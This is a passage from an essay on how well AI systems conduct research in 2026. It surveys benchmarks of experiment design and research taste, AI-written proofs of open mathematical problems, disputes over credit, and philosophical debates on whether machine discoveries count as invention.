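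Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own ways of answering the question. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

### Experiments with a clear score

A test from October 2026 gave a much better result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carried it out. Every run used the same agent, so a model gained nothing from being good at programming. For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the same eight tasks, such as selecting training data, under the same conditions.

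The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed about 2.3 times less computing power than the experts to reach the same scores. A score that took the best expert 40 hours of GPU time would take the model about 17. The margin of error on that factor is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the best models' advantage in computing efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power used, has doubled only about every fifteen months and shows no acceleration.

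This matters to the dispute about whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion, because a model that learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and a clear score, and they supplied the problems. Their results may not apply to projects like those that Kirgis and colleagues set.

Agents also do well in safety research where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public tests exist for all ten. The methods had to avoid doing much harm to the models' general abilities, and the best ones reduced the bad behaviour significantly.

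### Choosing the question

Agents do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's figure is about ten points either way.

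TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares more than 90,000 proposals, written by six models from the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals addressed the same problems and used the same general methods as the papers, but seldom the same concrete approaches.

Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated those proposals below the human papers, especially on their chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in none of the human papers. These ratings are predictions, since nobody has carried out most of those ideas.

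AI agents can already choose a research question and produce a finished paper on it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that did this five times without any research advice from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a specialist workshop, but rated their novelty low. One or two sentences from the designers about the research area changed the kind of research the system produced.

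These experiments fit a pattern in the survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues, which finds stronger evidence of self-improvement where evaluators are more reliable. The survey ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. Without outside feedback, models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, rounds of revision improved fluency and style more than accuracy.

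The largest group in the survey, 393 papers, is about systems that improve while in use, for example by revising their notes and tools. Progress here is recent. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish checking whether a piece of work has succeeded from choosing what deserves checking. People often treat both as a single problem of setting research directions, but better evaluators would help only with the first. A perfect proof checker can confirm a proof of any theorem, but it can't distinguish an important theorem from a pointless one. So the ranking of evaluators, which explains much of the evidence on self-improvement, doesn't help with choosing what to check.

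"When AI Builds Itself", a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a progression from people writing all the code to AI systems designing and training their successors. According to the essay, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted by May 2026, but choosing which problems matter remained a bottleneck. The company said that full recursive self-improvement had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

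The Decoder's account of Anthropic's position adds that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. People could still be a bottleneck. A researcher who chooses a project and leaves the next forty decisions to Claude has made about 2% of the decisions, but if she chose a bad project, the other forty hardly matter. To test how much the human decisions matter, a company could let Claude choose some of its projects and compare the results with those of projects chosen by people. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders see only what the leading companies decide to publish, so outsiders cannot easily make this comparison themselves.

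## Do machine discoveries count as genuine invention?

AI agents are still poor at choosing research questions, but mathematicians have left thousands of good ones open. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems answered many of these, including some that people had failed to answer for decades. An answer to an open problem is new to history, and an answer to a famous one is valuable, so these results meet the common definition of a creative product. People still doubt that they are inventions. Some think the results are less original than the headlines suggested, and others think that inventing also takes intention or understanding.

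### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden described three ways of reaching a new idea. People can combine familiar ideas that nobody had put together, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. They can explore a conceptual space, her term for a way of thinking with its own rules, as a chess player does when finding a strong new opening move. Or they can transform the space by changing a rule, which allows ideas that were impossible before. For example, Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to a line through any point not on it. In the 1820s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky allowed many instead and worked out a new geometry.

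People usually admire transformation most, but whether an idea transforms a space or only explores it depends on how broadly we define the space. Bolyai and Lobachevsky left the space of Euclidean geometry, but they were still exploring the larger space of possible axioms. Everything a computer prints lies in the space of things its hardware can print. If that means a computer can never transform anything, then people can't either, because all their ideas lie in the space of things a brain can think. It is more useful to ask whether an idea falls outside the space experts were working in.

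Boden predicted in 1998 that AI would have less trouble producing new ideas than judging them. This helps explain why machines had their most striking successes in mathematics, where a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct and people had already judged which problems were worth solving.

### What else might creativity require?

A diamond can be valuable and unlike any other diamond, but nobody calls the heat and pressure that formed it creative. Many philosophers therefore put conditions on the maker as well as on the product. In "The Philosophy of Creativity" (2010), Berys Gaut argued that a creative act must have a relevant purpose, so a lucky accident doesn't count. He argued that the maker must also have some understanding of the task, use judgement in applying any rules, and be able to evaluate the work in progress.

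Gaut's condition about understanding excludes purely mechanical search. But Charles Goodyear spent years mixing rubber with one substance after another before he discovered that sulphur and heat made it durable. If his search was as blind as it sounds, it may not have been very creative, but he certainly invented something. So a machine could perhaps fail Gaut's condition and still be an inventor.

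"Mechanical" also has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the argument about machines. Gaut was excluding searches that need no understanding of the problem. A language model's arithmetic follows fixed rules at every step, but that alone does not show that the model tries ideas blindly.

Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, applied a standard from animal psychology in "Insightful Artificial Intelligence" (2021). Psychologists look for insight when an animal solves an unfamiliar problem without physical trial and error. The classic example is a chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach a banana. Halina argued that AlphaGo has one important part of this ability, because it plays out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. But it lacks another part, generality, since it can't use its knowledge of Go for anything else. An ape can apply what it has learned about boxes in one setting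 to a problem in another.

Her conclusion was reasonable for AlphaGo, but the systems behind the results of 2026 are much more general. The same kind of language model works on fluid flow, geometry and computer code, and it can take a method from one field and try it in another.

### From one more sphere to 722 manuscripts

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, mostly explores. People give it a starting program and a program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the code, the scorer tests each new version, and the system keeps a varied collection of good programs for the models to change next. This is variation and selection, though the variations are educated guesses rather than random mutations.

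One of the problems given to DeepMind's AlphaEvolve asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the answer is still unknown, but the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Checking it takes little more than measuring the distances between 175,528 pairs of spheres. DeepMind's researchers tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. No one had found the 593-sphere arrangement before, but it is a small improvement, and people had already defined both the range of possible arrangements and the score used to judge them.

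On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. That would be a low success rate for a student doing exercises, but no person had solved any of these problems.

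OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026). A proof checker would have caught such an error, but fewer than half of the papers came with code it could check. For the others, the model's own judgement was the only safeguard until people read them. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a small number, though, and mathematicians make sign errors too.

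Specialists are the best judges of whether results like these matter. Henry Yuen, who works on the theory of quantum computing, had seen an earlier batch from OpenAI in August. One result concerned a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school, which led to some of his proudest work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote of several of the questions, "I feel their importance in my bones". He also described his feelings about the news as complicated, so he was not simply promoting the results.

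### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, each is built from n! products, which for 20 rows is about 2.4 × 10^18. The determinant's minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can calculate a 20-row determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of n.

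Most of the tools in the proof are old. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's paper adapts an idea of the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. The proof handles one case with an argument about the rank of matrices, a standard measure of how much independent information they hold. It handles the other with diagonalization, the method Turing used on the halting problem, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list.

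Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave his first impressions of both papers a day after they came out. He thought each began with a "highly nontrivial" compression step and ended with diagonalization, which he called "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate programme that mathematicians had developed with this question in mind.

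In Boden's terms, this looks more like combination than transformation. But mathematicians had known about diagonalization for well over a century and had worked on Valiant's conjecture for nearly fifty years without finding this combination.

### Which idea was new?

Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem is short enough to show in more detail what the machine borrowed and what it added. When ordinary space rotates around a vertical axis, points on the axis stay on it. The axis is therefore an invariant subspace, a part of the space that the transformation maps into itself. If we allow complex numbers, every linear transformation of a space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The problem is whether this is still true in a Hilbert space, a type of space with infinitely many dimensions that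 physicists use in quantum mechanics. It covers only bounded operators, which are transformations that never stretch anything by more than some fixed factor.

Experts had mostly announced the opposite answer to the invariant subspace problem from the one Claude found. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial invariant subspace, but withdrew their proof after a gap was found. Per Enflo, who had found counterexamples in a more general class of spaces, posted a paper in 2023 that also answered yes for Hilbert space. Claude's five-page paper of 2 December 2026 answers no by constructing an operator without such a subspace, so Claude cannot have copied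 its answer from these announcements.

The operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones built from finite blocks. Each block is nilpotent, meaning that applying it enough times turns every vector into zero. For example, the rule that turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b) gives (0, 0, 0) after three steps.

Claude drew on earlier work. On 5 November, while working on the problem, it read a construction from an October result by OpenAI. OpenAI had an easier target, an operator without *hyperinvariant* subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if it is invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one, meaning that applying the two operators in either order gives the same result. An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant ones.

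OpenAI separated its blocks with projections that commute with the operator. A projection P maps the whole space onto a smaller subspace and leaves points already there unchanged. Suppose P commutes with the operator T, and x is in the subspace, so Px = x. Then Tx = TPx = PTx, so Tx is also in the subspace, which makes the subspace invariant under T. A construction that relies on such projections therefore could not settle the harder problem, because a counterexample cannot have such an invariant subspace.

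Claude coupled copies of the same block with small disturbances, whereas OpenAI's construction separated the blocks with commuting projections. Matemáticas y sus fronteras identifies this as the technical difference between the two constructions. Claude's proof assumes that the finished operator has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction. An internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading OpenAI's construction.

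This new idea is fairly narrow and far less significant than non-Euclidean geometry. But mathematicians often make progress this way, by finding and replacing the one feature that stops a known method from going further. The borrowed construction very probably came from another AI model, since OpenAI's models were producing the company's mathematical results that autumn.

### Borrowed ideas

One objection is that these systems only recombine human knowledge. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi argued in "On the Creativity of Large Language Models", which first appeared in 2023, that a language model learns to follow the distribution of its training text, so it is unlikely to produce anything really surprising and may be capable of combination at most. Their point about training was good at the time, but companies have since also used reinforcement learning, which can make a model more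 likely to use a line of reasoning that was rare in the text it learned from.

Human mathematicians also recombine much of what others have done. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s relied on Ken Ribet's discovery that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about certain curves, and on methods from many other people. People still credit Wiles with invention, and a standard that denied machines this credit because they recombine existing ideas would also deny it to nearly every mathematician.

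Perhaps machines combine and explore, while people still make the bigger changes of direction. This more limited objection is harder to answer, and the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, supports it. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with some tiny part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can.

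Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a rival team that also used AI both relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which departed radically from what most mathematicians were doing. According to Scientific American, the two had focused on a term in the equations that most experts leave out because they assume it makes no difference. In this case, humans departed from accepted practice and the machines helped carry their idea through.

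Fortnow expects such a division to last for at least one problem, P versus NP, the most famous question in his field. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that the problem needs new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". He admitted in the same post that he had not foreseen in 2022 that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

His prediction could also turn out to be wrong, and a transformation may take a long time to recognise. Évariste Galois died in 1832, but his papers, which transformed algebra, did not appear in print until 1846. Nobody can yet know whether any of the machine proofs of 2026 has started a new subject.

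Some machine discoveries have at least led to new work. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow recounts that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly posted simpler proofs of their own after OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain puzzles take to solve. Machines therefore seem able to meet Delacroix's condition that an original work must have a future.

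### Other people's problems

Humans also chose most of the problems. OpenAI's model worked on a list of about 4,000, and the more famous ones, such as Valiant's conjecture, were decades old. Posing a good problem can be a major invention. Valiant had to define the classes VP and VNP before anyone could ask whether they were different, and his definitions turned a vague sense that permanents are hard to compute into a statement that a person or a machine could prove.

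Humans choose the problems these machines work on, but we don't usually deny people credit for solving someone else's problem. Henri Poincaré asked a famous question about three-dimensional shapes in 1904, and mathematicians honour Grigori Perelman for answering it about a century later. So the machines deserve no credit for the questions, but they could still deserve credit for the answers. The human choice of problems is a stronger objection to calling them complete researchers.

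### Who deserves the credit?

In 2026 OpenAI also gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force holding atomic nuclei together, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof but found that the earlier work it builds on "is not properly credited".

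The dispute over Navier–Stokes was more bitter. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and with several AI models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress in the week before its announcement and adopted the same method. The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins. He said the company's model had independently solved a related problem by totally different means. He acknowledged, however, that its full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

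Missing credit is partly a matter of fairness between people, which doesn't affect whether machines can invent. Perelman turned down a million-dollar prize in 2010, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had used, had contributed at least as much as he had. Perelman's own ideas were still new, and a paper with poor references can likewise contain a real discovery.

Where an idea came from affects how much of it is new. By Kronfeldner's test, an idea is original only if its maker did not simply take it from somebody else. If a model received the decisive step from a researcher's unpublished work, it would deserve much less credit than if it found that step itself. *No. 025* (Torres, 2026) quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz's observation that formal verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". The companies hold most of the evidence about an idea's origin, including the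 training data and the records of what their models read. Claude's paper on invariant subspaces is a better precedent, because it acknowledges OpenAI's construction and lets readers compare the two.

People sometimes give the machine most of the credit. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI" with minimal intellectual help from people. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Researchers have a strong incentive to claim the ideas in their own papers, so their statement is good evidence that the ideas came from the model.

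### Does the machine grasp what it has found?

A machine might find a correct proof without understanding it, and mathematicians know from experience that the two are different. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a difficult proof by Johan Håstad until he thought he had checked every step. His supervisor then asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none. He also admits he gave up on fully understanding some of the best-known theorems in his field.

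Fortnow's example only partly supports the reply that people often don't understand proofs either. He was reading the proof, and Håstad, who found it, presumably did understand it. We should ask whether an AI model shows the signs of understanding we normally look for in someone who finds a proof, such as explaining why it works and adapting it to a new purpose. Claude adapted OpenAI's construction to a harder problem, which required it to somehow find the part that would not carry over. Fortnow also recommends that readers who get stuck in a proof ask an AI for help.

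The Yang–Mills proof is more mixed evidence. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. So the submission was good, but either the model or OpenAI's staff had not seen exactly what the construction needed to establish, and we can't tell which from this episode.

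Lindsay Brainard raised a different objection in "The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation" (2023), arguing that creativity requires both agency and curiosity, a motivation to find things out, and that current AI has neither. Some of the evidence from research agents fits her argument. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested soon gave up their most ambitious aims. Chen and colleagues mention "scientific amnesia", in which systems get better results from one project to the next but accumulate no knowledge of method. A curious person would probably try to work out why something had worked.

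In a 2026 post about another of Claude's mathematical results, Anthropic wrote that the model was "skeptical at first", reached its finding after "some encouraging prompts", and was surprised by it. A model's written expression of surprise is weak evidence that it feels any, because its training data contain many descriptions of surprised people. The need for encouragement is more informative, since it suggests that the model would have stopped too early on its own. But many doctoral students also need encouragement, and some people invent things mainly for money. Curiosity makes invention more likely, but it isn't part of the definition. Brainard could accept this and say that she was describing the kind of creativity we prize in people, which is narrower than the ability to produce an invention.

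### Must somebody mean it?

The results of 2026 settle the old doubt about whether a mechanism can create anything new to history. A language model carries out fixed arithmetic, usually with some random numbers, so it is a mechanical process. Claude's operator was new to history, and mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether such an operator existed. A follower of Descartes can still reply that the total cause of the discovery includes all the human mathematics in the training data. That is true, but as Turing suggested in his reply to Lovelace, a mathematician's education is also part of the cause of the mathematician's discoveries.

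Proving more theorems by machine will not settle whether invention requires a maker who intends the result. Suppose a person and a machine with no inner life produce the same proof, word for word. Other mathematicians would find both copies equally useful and could not tell from the text which came from the machine. Anyone who counts only the person's proof as an invention is relying on a fact about the maker, which more machine proofs would not establish.

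In *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026), James Pearson, Matthew Dennis and Marc Cheong argue that philosophers should stop treating intention as a general condition of creativity. They think the condition once helped people identify reliable sources of new and valuable things, but now biases them against good work by machines. They would instead ask whether a source consistently produces new and valuable things, and require intention only in particular areas. This seems sensible for mathematics and engineering, where people mainly want the result, but not for a letter of condolence, whose value depends on somebody having meant it.

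Boden thought the question of whether a computer could *really* be creative was partly a philosophical puzzle about meaning and partly a request for a moral and political decision. American courts have had to make a decision of this kind. Under the Patent Act, how an invention came about cannot count against its patentability, so Goodyear's long search would have been no obstacle. But when Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light and listed his AI system as the inventor, a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being. The judges based the ruling on the word "individual" in the statute and said they did not need to consider the nature of invention.
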